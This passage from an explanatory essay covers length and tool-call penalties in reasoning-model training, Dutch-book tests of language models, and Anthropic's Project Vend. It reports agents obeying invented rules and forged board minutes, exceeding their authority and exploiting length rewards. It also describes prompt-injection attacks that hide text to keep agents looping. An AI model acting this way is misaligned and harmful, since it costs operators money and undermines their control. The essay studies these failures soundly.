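| AIME 2025 | 23.3% (8.6) | 24.2% (2.5) |

Average accuracy fell by about one point. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the larger drop there amounts to little more than one question. At 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose slightly on two of the tests and fell slightly on the third.

Accuracy may have held up because the penalty was mild compared with the one in the worked example. Even with the maximum of 16 calls, a correct answer earned 0.2, while a wrong one earned −1. For a model that succeeds 80% of the time, a first call was worth making if it raised that rate by only about two percentage points.

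Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that a uniform penalty on tool calls will suppress useful calls on hard questions. They scale the penalty by the share of attempts that solve the question, so it disappears when none do. They also have the model make at least two of its 16 attempts at each question without tools, which shows whether it needs them. Their 7-billion-parameter model made 18% fewer calls across nine benchmarks than one trained with ordinary GRPO, and performed better. The reduction came from questions that required searching for facts, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 per question; on mathematics, both models made about one. They also changed how the training update weights individual tokens, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

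### Charging for reasoning

Li and colleagues tested a fixed penalty for each reasoning step, which was about 350 tokens long. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 mathematics problems and compared several ways of penalising length. All the trained versions below were also rewarded for steps that made the correct answer more probable.

| Version | AIME 2024 | Average accuracy, five tests | Average tokens |
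|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7% | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| No charge | 32.5% | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Fixed charge per step | 25.2% | 49.1% | 2,250 |
| Adaptive charge | 33.9% | 53.4% | 3,486 |

The model trained with the fixed charge scored 7.3 points lower on AIME 2024, and 3.4 points lower on average, than the version trained without a charge. This is a better comparison than one with the untrained model, because it shows what the same training could achieve. Compared with the untrained model, the fixed charge seems to have done little harm on AIME 2024, and average accuracy went up.

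The adaptive penalty targets waste more directly. It applies only to runs longer than the median correct run on the same problem, and it falls mainly on steps that do little to raise the probability of the correct answer. It would penalize a useless loop heavily, but a check that finds no mistake may also leave that probability unchanged, and it would then be penalized like a loop.

Peng and colleagues suggest that length penalties do damage on hard problems because those problems tend to need longer solutions, so a fixed penalty per token subtracts more from the reward for each correct answer. With k at 0.0001, a correct answer of 8,000 tokens earns only 0.2, barely more than a wrong one. But in their experiment, the biggest loss came on the easiest test. A plain length penalty cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 81.2% to 76.1%, and its answers from 1,683 tokens to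 421. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 21.9% to 23.3%, though a model trained without the penalty reached 25.0%. One possible reason is that when every attempt at an easy problem succeeds, the rewards differ only by length, so training can only favor shorter answers.

He and colleagues found that answer length mattered most on questions that the Qwen3 models sometimes solved. On those questions, accuracy was highest when an answer was near the average length of the correct answers, and lower when it was much shorter or longer. Length made little difference on questions that the models nearly always or almost never solved.

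### Collapse

A length penalty can also make a model stop reasoning almost entirely. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a range of rewards and looked for a lasting fall in both accuracy and answer length, which they call reward collapse. It occurred with all eight methods that varied the reward for wrong answers continuously with length, and with one of the six other methods. A weight of 0.01 on wrong answers, a thirtieth of the weight on correct ones, was enough to cause it. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 88.8% to 65.8%, and the average answer shrank from 5,553 tokens to 901.

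Lee and colleagues base their explanation on GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of two wrong answers, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 1,001, both have an advantage of zero if the reward depends only on correctness. If the reward also penalizes wrong answers for length, the two rewards differ by a tiny amount, but the standard deviation is tiny too, so the division produces advantages of +1 and −1. These are as large as if one answer had been right and the other wrong. Reducing the penalty's coefficient, k, doesn't help, because k cancels out. For two answers, the advantages stay at +1 and −1 as the lengths converge, although Lee and colleagues claim that they grow without limit.

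In the formula that Lee and colleagues print for the runs with small weights, shorter wrong answers are penalized more, the reverse of a length penalty. Unless that is a misprint, pressure to shorten wrong answers cannot explain why those runs collapsed. The plain penalty, which penalizes every answer in proportion to its length, is unambiguous, and training with it ended at 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens.

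Penalizing tokens only in correct answers is safer, but it can still fail. Lee and colleagues ran that version from two random starting points, and one run collapsed. They class the other as stable because it kept 84.4% accuracy on MATH-500, but its score on AIME 2025 fell from 30% to 10%. Here too, k cancels whenever every answer in a group is correct. Lee and colleagues' remedy lowers the penalty when accuracy drops and raises it slowly otherwise. With it, the model kept 88.4% accuracy on MATH-500 while using 62% fewer tokens.

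He et al. saw a different failure when they penalized every answer of a 4-billion-parameter model for its length. Answers became shorter at first, but then wrong answers began to get longer again. They suspect that the model was losing its ability to finish a valid solution. When they instead rewarded models for longer answers, length went up, but later in training the models increasingly repeated themselves in cycles. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* reports that models learn to exploit rewards for length and that a repetition penalty reduces the problem. This penalty targets the repetition itself, so an equally long answer made of useful tokens would not incur it.

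### Can resource pressure exist without outcome pressure?

When only correct answers are penalized for length, the score is S(o, c) = r(o)(1 − kc), where r(o) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer's score falls as c rises, which is resource pressure. At any fixed c below 1/k, a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, so there is also outcome pressure. Wrong answers score 0 whatever the value of c, so this kind of penalty rewards thrift only in runs that succeed.

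If the penalty applies to every answer, the score is r(o) − kc, which also contains both pressures. But GRPO compares runs only within a group, so when all the runs in a group have the same outcome, they differ only in resource use, and resource pressure acts alone for that update. This can remove loops if the runs all succeeded, but if they all failed, the easiest way to improve the score is to give up sooner. A score of −c alone would be highest for an agent that stopped at once, and a model that collapses into very short answers has moved in that direction. Developers therefore also have to reward some outcomes to get a useful agent.

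They don't have to rank those outcomes in detail. Suppose a task accepts A, B or C, and the three take two, four and six steps to obtain. A reward for results doesn't change an agent's circular preferences among them. A penalty per step favours A, then B if A is unavailable, then C. This ranking can't be circular, because it follows the number of steps, and it would change if those numbers did. If all three took the same number of steps, the penalty would favour none of them, and the agent could keep its circular preferences as long as it didn't spend steps trading back and forth.

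Training that applies the same penalty to each step on every task pushes the agent toward one kind of consistency, in how many steps it will take for a given gain in success. Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls to add one percentage point of success on one task but refuses a single call that would add ten points on another. It is making the mistake of Yudkowsky's trader Alice, who valued oranges differently from one trade to the next. It could succeed more often with fewer calls by moving calls from the first task to the second.

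The more successful methods treat hard and easy questions differently. Chen and colleagues apply a smaller penalty on hard questions, and Li and colleagues allow more steps on problems that need longer solutions. Even when the penalty is fixed, GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so the effective penalty varies from group to group. An agent trained in these ways may learn to make a call on a hard question for a gain too small to justify one on an easy question. In principle, a developer who cared only about total successes and total calls could do better by moving some of those calls to the easy questions.

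## Betting tests and training against a bookie

Task rewards and length penalties change a model without anyone betting against it, but researchers can add a bettor themselves. Some use one to test a model, measuring how much the bettor could win from its answers. Others include one in training and penalize the model for the bettor's winnings.

### The largest guaranteed profit

The test relies on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of stated probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if no Dutch book exists against it. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore compute the best Dutch book and use its profit to measure incoherence.

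Suppose a model states probabilities p₁ to pₙ for n events, and the logical relations between the events leave m possible outcomes. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 if it doesn't. A bettor buys bᵢ shares in event i at the price pᵢ, and each share pays 1 if the event happens. A negative bᵢ means that he sells shares. The arbitrage profit is

ℓ(p) = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

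The sum is the bettor's gain in outcome j, the minimum is his gain in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the largest worst-case gain he can get by choosing his bets. Without the limit on his total stake, he could keep doubling any winning set of bets. This is a linear programme whose solution gives the bets b and the largest number t for which the gain is at least t in every outcome. Standard software solves it exactly.

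In Andrews and Sarkar's example, a model forecasts a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. It gives a 40.00% chance of a return between −1 and 0, and a 38.33% chance of one between 0 and 1. In a separate session, it gives 81.67% to the whole range from −1 to 1, although the two parts add up to only 78.33%. The bettor buys a £1 share in each part and sells one in the whole.

| Where the return falls | First part, bought at 40.00p | Second part, bought at 38.33p | Whole, sold at 81.67p | Total |
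|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | +60.00p | −38.33p | −18.33p | +3.34p |
| Between 0 and 1 | −40.00p | +61.67p | −18.33p | +3.34p |
| Anywhere else | −40.00p | −38.33p | +81.67p | +3.34p |

He makes 3.34p on three shares, or about 0.011 per unit staked. Andrews and Sarkar prove that this profit per unit staked is also the distance to consistency, the furthest any stated probability must move to reach the nearest consistent set. Here, the probability of each part must rise by about 1.1 percentage points, and the probability of the whole must fall by the same amount. For an event and its negation with stated probabilities p and q, the formula reduces to |p + q − 1|/2, so the agent that gave heads 60% and tails 70% loses 0.15 per unit staked.

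Paleka and colleagues use a different betting market, whose prices move as the bettor trades, and their measure counts errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. If one forecaster gives an event and its negation probabilities of 50% and 60%, and another gives them 89% and 1%, both totals are ten points away from 100%. Andrews and Sarkar's formula gives an arbitrage profit of 0.05 for both forecasters, but Paleka and colleagues' formula gives about 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second.

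### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for 100 stock-days in total. They gave each model the stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, without the company's name, and asked for probabilities for the next day's return. Four ranges of return can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. They asked each question in a new session, as would happen if each came from a different user.

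The mean profit ranged from 0.002 against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2. On an average stock-day, making Mistral's 14 answers consistent would have required changing at least one by about 20 percentage points. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of the profit. The profit against GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.01 on only six of the 100 stock-days.

More consistent models also forecast better. The rank correlation between arbitrage profit and forecast error, measured by the Brier score, was 0.91. But the Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while the profits differed by a factor of nearly 100. Some models' training data may also have included the outcomes, which would improve their accuracy. Consistency also doesn't require knowledge. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly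 coherent.

The experiments on what raises or lowers the profit used only GPT-OSS-120B. In one set of trials, the question came with a short note from the user, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the seven notes increased the profit, some about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the user admits to knowing little about forecasting but has a gut feeling of around 70%. The gut-feeling note may increase the profit by pulling every answer towards 70%, whichever event the question is about. If it moved an event from 30% to 50% and left the event's negation at 70%, the two would add up to 120%.

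The model can give consistent probabilities when it sees related questions together, but it does not reliably do so across sessions. Adding separate questions about pairs of stocks, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the profit by 0.0024. Asking about an event and its negation in the same query lowered the profit, and asking about all 14 events in one query brought it almost to zero. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times.

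A philosophy paper, *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that any next-word predictor will inevitably state probabilities that allow a Dutch book and have preferences that allow a money pump. Even if that is right, the existence of a Dutch book doesn't determine how much a bettor could win. In these tests, the amount varied from almost nothing to a fifth of the stake, depending on the model and on how the questions were presented.

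Nobody could trade on any of these forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar say that the profits they calculate measure incoherence and are not financial returns. They include profits for forecasts of stock returns ten years ahead, and no one can settle bets on those yet. The linear programme finds the inconsistency and arranges the losing bets, which meets the first two conditions for an exploiter. But the model loses nothing and doesn't change, so the test puts no pressure on it unless a developer acts on the result.

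### Do preferences become consistent with scale?

The best-known evidence on preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025). Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of statements describing outcomes, then fitted a score to each outcome, treating inconsistent choices as random noise around the scores. According to *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences were stable and transitive, and more coherent in larger and more capable models. If that holds generally, scale might remove models' vulnerability to money pumps without any bettor.

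Ajayi and colleagues doubt this because a utility function that fits one fixed set of choices may not fit new ones. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, to make seven-step ladders. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of it to that alternative. They compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, and counted how often a model's preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

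On average, this happened in only 59.5% of cases, although the same models picked the better of two steps on one ladder 97% of the time. Larger models did not consistently do better. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the mid-sized model did best, and letting a model reason before answering helped more than using the largest model.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
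| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

These scores don't show how often a trader could profit. A model can fail a ladder by losing a single comparison out of 20. If it chooses an outcome 90% of the time and an improved version 85% of the time, it still prefers both to the alternative, so there is no cycle. A money pump would need the model to prefer the better version to the worse, the worse version to the alternative, and the alternative to the better version. The measure can also be too lenient, because a model that chooses the outcome every time at every step passes without responding to the improvements.

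In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain the inconsistencies. Seven open models compared every pair among 50 items on four subjects: jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and whom a runaway car should hit. Suppose a model picks A over B and B over C, each at least half the time. If its choices came from one ranking plus independent noise, it would pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain in nearly every case, even with the wording and the order of the options held fixed.

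Some of the violations were cycles. GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But a model can also break the rule without a cycle. For example, a model that picks A over B and B over C 70% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, breaks the rule but still ranks the three items in order.

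Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several consistent rankings, using one for each answer. Combining these rankings can produce cycles, as majority voting can on a company board. Their statistical model of such mixtures often predicted unseen choices better than a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the runaway car and half-lives. For city populations, the mixture looked like confusion about particular cities. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one.

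Larger models' preferences were not always more unified. A single ranking fit Gemma 4 31B's preferences on the runaway car, while the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B needed about two. On jokes, the larger model needed about three rankings and the smaller model needed one. The two 2026 studies therefore don't rule out that some preferences become more coherent with scale, but they are evidence against a general law.

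A trader could also exploit a mixture of rankings, even without a cycle. If the model sometimes ranks A above B and sometimes B above A, and will pay for what it prefers at the time, the trader can charge it a penny to swap B for A, then another penny to swap back when its preference reverses. Neither study made the models pay for anything. According to Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) showed that one can build Dutch books and money pumps directly from language models' inconsistent answers. Their remedy processes the answers afterwards and does not change the model.

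### From a measurement to a penalty

Andrews, the economist who co-wrote the stock study, proposes making the bettor's profit part of training. Researchers would generate artificial choice problems, collect the model's answers and penalize the model based on how inconsistent they are, without needing to know which answers are right. He describes three penalties, each based on a theorem that gives the exact conditions under which some consistent set of beliefs or preferences could explain the choices.

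For probabilities, the penalty is the arbitrage profit. For preferences, the model chooses what to buy with a budget at different prices. Suppose that apples cost £2 and pears £1, and it spends £10 on four apples and two pears. The next day apples cost £1 and pears £2, and it spends £10 on two apples and four pears. Each day, it could have bought the other day's basket for £8, so the first choice implies that it prefers the first basket, and the second choice implies the reverse. Buying the same two baskets in the opposite order would have cost £16 instead of £20.

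Andrews would measure this with an index that economists already use. The index is the largest fraction e for which multiplying every budget by e removes the contradiction. Here e is 0.8, because at £8 neither purchase shows a clear preference over the other basket, so the penalty, 1 − e, is 0.2. Economists also have indices of how much money a money pump could extract from a shopper, but these can jump when a choice changes slightly, which makes them awkward for training. The third penalty covers portfolios whose payoffs depend on uncertain events. It is zero only when every portfolio could be explained by one set of beliefs and one utility function in which each extra pound is worth no more than the last.

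The penalties can apply to different wordings of the same problem, which next-token prediction never compares. Andrews also suggests using a second model to look for problems on which the first is likely to contradict itself. He reports no training run, so his paper shows that researchers can compute such penalties but not how training with them would affect a model.

### A forecaster that arbitrages itself

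Paleka and colleagues tried a less ambitious method that corrects a model's answers without training it. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, writes logically related ones, and gets a forecast for each from an ordinary model. It then calculates the prices a bettor would move the market to, and returns the price for the original question as the corrected forecast. If the model gives an event 50% and its negation 60%, the corrected forecasts are about 45% and 55%.

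Even this correction doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The corrected forecaster compares the first question with the second and answers about 55%. When asked the second, it compares it with the third and answers about 65%, so its answers still differ. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the correction repeatedly, up to four times, to forecasts from GPT-4o-mini. Consistency improved on the checks they corrected for, most of all on negation, but neither consistency on other checks nor accuracy reliably improved. Making related forecasts consistent lowers their total Brier error but can make any one of them worse, and this forecaster reports only one.

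Dragonevskiy applied a similar correction, also without training, to a small model's answers to factual questions. Reconciling claims with their negations raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%, but reconciling two wordings of the same claim lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8%, probably because neither answer was much better than a guess.

Paleka and colleagues suggested training models on such checks but warned that a model could learn to pass them without forecasting any better. For example, a model that answers 50% to every question passes the checks for negation and paraphrase.

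### Training against a trader

This happened when Dragonevskiy put a trader into the training of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model answered yes-or-no questions, and its probability of answering yes counted as its price for the claim. The training loss, in the form it eventually took, was

L = task loss + λ × trader's profit + μ(p − t)²

The task loss rewards correct answers to factual questions. The trader can bet on a claim with price p and its negation with price q, for a profit of |p + q − 1|/2, or on one claim asked in two formats, for half the difference between the two prices. The last term is a calibration term that compares the price p with the truth t, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one.

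The first experiment left out the calibration term and set λ to 1. Dragonevskiy did not have to train this trader, because a formula gives its best bets. On claims that the model had not seen in training, the median profit from negations was 0.331 after training on the task alone and 0.003 with the trader. But two of the four runs collapsed. The model's prices became consistent by ceasing to track the truth, and it did no better than chance on questions that required a short chain of inference. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. The model either priced everything at 50% or gave extreme prices that agreed with each other but had little to do with which claims were true.

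A second experiment added the calibration term and ran the main version ten times. Eight runs met the standard for stability, one narrowly missed it and one clearly got worse. Accuracy on new facts averaged 84.8%, against 83.2% for training on the task alone. Dragonevskiy credits the calibration term, though he had also lowered λ to 0.3 and started keeping the best checkpoint from each run. The lower λ was not essential, since four runs with λ back at 1 also kept their accuracy. Keeping the best checkpoint may have helped, since all of these runs did it.

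He later trained the same model with the calibration term and no trader, which separates their effects.

| Trader's profit | Before training | Task only | Task and calibration | Task, calibration and trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Same claim in two formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

Calibration alone more than halved the profit on negations, because it pushes a claim and its negation towards opposite answers. It had no effect on disagreement between formats. Only the trader reduced it, and about a third remained.

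Dragonevskiy also tried a trader that had to learn where the profits were. A small network divided its stake between four real betting opportunities and four decoys, in which the two claims had no logical connection. Its inputs were the prices and some surface features of the wording, with no label marking the decoys. By the end it placed 75% of its stake on the real opportunities, up from about half. The model trained against it became about as consistent as the one trained against the exact trader, but its accuracy on chains of inference was lower, at 73.5%, and more variable.

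Some of the effect carried over to relations that the trader never bet on. The model's prices became more consistent with the rule that if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C. Training on the task alone made them less consistent. With a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, training against the trader also reduced the profit on a negation phrase not used in training, from 0.126 to 0.005, though the profit on the phrase used in training fell almost to zero.

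Larger models were less stable. With the same settings, one of four runs on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed. All four follow-up runs with a lower λ or a higher μ avoided collapse, but four runs are too few to be sure that these changes prevent it. The model had also started with prices close to 0% or 100% on almost every claim, including claims about invented things for which 50% would be the honest answer. Such prices can be perfectly consistent, so the arbitrage profit cannot distinguish a well-informed model from an overconfident one.

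The trader nevertheless meets all four conditions for an exploiter, because Dragonevskiy built the training to meet them. It queries the model on related claims together, places bets that the model loses, and adds its profit to the training loss, and gradient descent then changes the model. The trader can bet only on the relations that someone has given it. Since n unrelated yes-or-no claims have 2ⁿ possible outcomes, a full search for Dutch books soon becomes impractical, and Dragonevskiy's traders bet on only two claims at a time. His training claims also came from sentence templates, and nobody yet knows whether the method works on ordinary text.

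### Many consistent answers

In the money pump, the agent becomes consistent as a by-product, because it has to stop going in circles to stop wasting money, whereas in training against a bookie the penalty measures inconsistency itself. The example here is a true claim, with four pairs of prices for the claim and its negation.

| Claim | Negation | Trader's profit | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
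| 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 90% | 0 | 1.62 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The trader makes the same profit from an accurate model, an ignorant one and one that has everything backwards. The only pair of prices penalised is more accurate than those of the ignorant and backwards models. The penalty pushes both prices down equally, towards 70% and 30%, and would do the same if the claim were false. Only the task loss or the calibration term can teach the model which answer is true.

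The same holds for preferences. A penalty on cycles treats all six rankings of three items alike, whichever item comes first.

This pressure is neither resource pressure nor outcome pressure. The penalty depends on how several answers fit together, so it cannot be written as a score S(o, c) for a single run. The trader's profit is only a number in the loss, so the model has no money to save, and the penalty is the same whether the model used ten tokens or ten thousand. In practice, developers would combine this penalty with other rewards, which may apply either pressure or both.

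The model can settle on different sets of consistent answers, depending on where it starts and on the rest of its training. In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, some runs ended up informative and others uninformative, though they differed only in their random seed. Andrews makes a similar point about goals, noting that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. If most of a model's choices already lean towards a bad objective, penalizing inconsistency could remove the exceptions.

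## Users and attackers

Once developers release an agent, it deals with people who gain when it makes a mistake. A customer who talks a shop's agent into a discount saves real money, whereas the trader's gain in Dragonevskiy's experiments was only a number in a formula. The best-documented case is Project Vend, in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office.

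### A shop that gave things away

Anthropic first ran the shop for about a month in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shopkeeper was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, with instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, set prices, keep notes and chat with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesalers.

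The customers were Anthropic's employees, who immediately began testing what Claudius would agree to. It gave out many discount codes, then let other people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including one of the tungsten cubes that had become a craze in the office, and quoted prices for the cubes without finding out what they cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

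One employee asked why Claudius offered staff 25% off when staff made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but was offering them again within days. At those figures, the shop collects about 75% of its list prices, so it loses money on anything it has marked up by less than a third. Some of its failures involved no pressure. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

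Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the following months, when newer Claude models ran the business and it expanded to New York and London. Claudius became much better at honest dealings, but employees found new tricks. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius was ready to go ahead until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote to name a new AI manager, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had backed one suggestion. Claudius believed this and eventually announced that a human colleague, Mihir, was the elected chief executive.

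In November 2025, Anthropic let nearly 70 journalists message Claudius, an AI agent running a vending machine. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal described the three-week trial in an article that To Vima, a Greek newspaper, republished. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* adds that Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase. After more than 140 messages, one reporter persuaded it to play a Soviet vending machine, and it declared a one-day free-for-all. Another cited a company rule that did not exist and told it to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave it away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

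After a week, a version with a newer model took over. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive. For a while this version refused to lower prices. Then the reporter who had invented the Soviet machine produced forged board minutes that suspended Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again.

### Deceived, but not money-pumped

Neither Anthropic nor Stern sorts these episodes by what failed, and some of them would fit more than one category. This is the most natural classification:

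| Episode | What failed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discount codes and free items | Deference to customers | Lost revenue |
| Discounts ended, then restored | Deference to customers | More lost revenue |
| Metal cubes priced without research | False belief about their cost | Prices below cost |
| Onion contract | False belief about the law | None, because an employee objected |
| Job offer to a security officer | False belief about its own authority | None, because an employee objected |
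| Election of Mihir | False belief about a vote | Anthropic had to restore control |
| Soviet vending machine | Deference to a customer | A free-for-all |
| PlayStation | Deference to customers | Given away |
| Invented company rule | Instruction from the wrong party | All prices cut to zero |
| Forged board minutes | Instruction from the wrong party | All prices cut to zero |

None of the ten was a money pump in the strict sense. The metal cubes come closest, because buying at one price and selling at a lower one leaves the shop with less money and no cubes. But Claudius had set its prices without looking up the cost, and a strict money pump cannot depend on the agent's ignorance. For a strict money pump, a customer would have to buy a cube for $40, sell it back for $50 and buy it again for $40, with Claudius aware of every price and willing each time. Neither Anthropic nor Stern describes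 such a trade. Anthropic mentions employees who saw an arbitrage opportunity and tried to buy gold bars below the market price, but doesn't say whether they succeeded. They could have profited from a single underpriced sale, without any cycle in Claudius's preferences.

One way to tell deception from a money pump is to supply the missing fact and repeat the offer. The agents dropped the onion contract once they learned about the law, and Claudius withdrew the job offer once it learned that it could not hire people. An agent with cyclic preferences would keep trading, because its trades don't depend on a missing fact.

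Claudius acknowledged that the discounts were a problem and then offered them again, so ignorance doesn't explain them. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful led it to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Someone who gives friends snacks because they enjoy pleasing them gets something in return, so the friends have not money-pumped them. Claudius, too, may have lost only in terms of profit, the measure its instructions set.

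The restored discounts are nevertheless the best evidence of inconsistency in the project. Claudius favoured ending discounts when talking to a critic but granting them when talking to customers. Someone could exploit this by charging Claudius each time it changed its mind, as they could with the shifting rankings that Chawla and colleagues found. Nobody did, and the loss came from the discounts themselves, which would have cost at least as much if Claudius had consistently favoured them.

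Consistency would not have protected it from the forged minutes either. Suppose an agent believes that a board document is 90% likely to be genuine, that disobeying a genuine one would do $500 of harm, and that obeying a forgery would do $1,000 of harm. The expected harm is $450 from disobeying and $100 from obeying, so a perfectly coherent agent obeys, and its mistake is in the 90% estimate.

The same holds for agents that trade shares. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gave three language models a position in a stock and then a single fake headline. All three sold the whole position. They also sold everything when shown the false press release that cost the American company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Selling would be reasonable if the news were true, and many human investors evidently thought so in 2000. A person who plants such a story can profit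 by betting that the price will fall, whether or not the agents' preferences are consistent.

### Keeping an agent from stopping

Other attackers make the agent waste computing power rather than taking anything from it. An agent usually works in a loop, taking a step and then judging whether it has finished. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on that judgement. The attacker hides misleading text in material the agent will read as it works, so that the agent keeps going after it should have stopped.

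The tests covered eight language models on 60 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools. With ten fixed kinds of text, the agents took an average of 2.33 times as many steps as normal. When an automated attacker adapted the text to each model and task, the average rose to 3.57 times, and the largest increase was 25-fold. Token use rose 3.93-fold.

The effect varied widely between models. Under the fixed texts, GLM-5 took 1.31 times as many steps as normal, while GPT-4o-mini took 3.50 times as many. Three of the ten texts made Kimi-K2-Thinking finish slightly sooner. Tasks whose answers the agent could check were less affected than open-ended ones. One kind of text increased steps 3.58-fold on technology questions but 1.68-fold on mathematics.

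These figures come from simulated tools that returned invented but realistic results, so they may not apply to agents on the real web. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, were also about two years old. The adaptive attacker could make up to 20 rounds of attempts on each task, which would be hard for someone who plants text on a web page and waits.

If the agent's answer stays the same, this attack has the same effect as a money pump but a different cause. The agent continues because it wrongly believes the task is unfinished, and an agent with perfectly consistent preferences would also continue if it believed that. Xu and colleagues measured the extra steps but not the accuracy of the answers, so some attacks may have changed the answers as well.

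### From a loss to a correction

When a customer cheats a shop's agent, whoever funds the shop is the first to lose money. Claudius's parameters stayed the same whether it made or lost money, and the threat of bankruptcy was only a sentence in its instructions. An attacker who keeps an agent running drives up the bill for whoever pays for the computing. Xu and colleagues cite an industry article for the claim that an agent stuck in a loop can use up thousands of dollars in an afternoon.

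Someone with power over the agent then has to notice the problem. A customer who gets free goods has little reason to report it, and an agent that gives the right answer but takes three times as long as it should may just seem slow. Project Vend was unusual because its operators were looking for failures and its customers enjoyed talking about them. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an entry in a public register of AI incidents with partly AI-generated text, records the losses.

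After that, the operators have to choose a response. Anthropic and Andon Labs used several at once:

| Response | What they did |
|---|---|
| Retraining | None for shopkeeping, though newer general-purpose Claude models replaced Sonnet 3.7 |
| New rules | Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, and Cash supervised its finances |
| New tools | The stock list showed what Claudius had paid, and customers could pay before it placed an order |
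| Filters | No new filters against manipulation |
| Withdrawal | Andon Labs shut down the newspaper's shop at the end of the trial |

The business began to make money, and Anthropic credits the compulsory research as one of the most effective changes. The supervisor, Cash, had less effect than the headline figures suggest. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. A full refund gives up as much revenue as four 25% discounts on the same item, so the new rule partly shifted losses from discounts to refunds. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

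Anthropic also admits that its employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts. Discounts may have fallen partly because customers pushed less and partly because the agent had become better at refusing, and nobody ran a comparison that would separate the two. The newspaper's trial suggests that fatigue mattered, because new customers made the later version fail within the two weeks that remained. However, the model in that trial had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude, according to Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that ran the tests.

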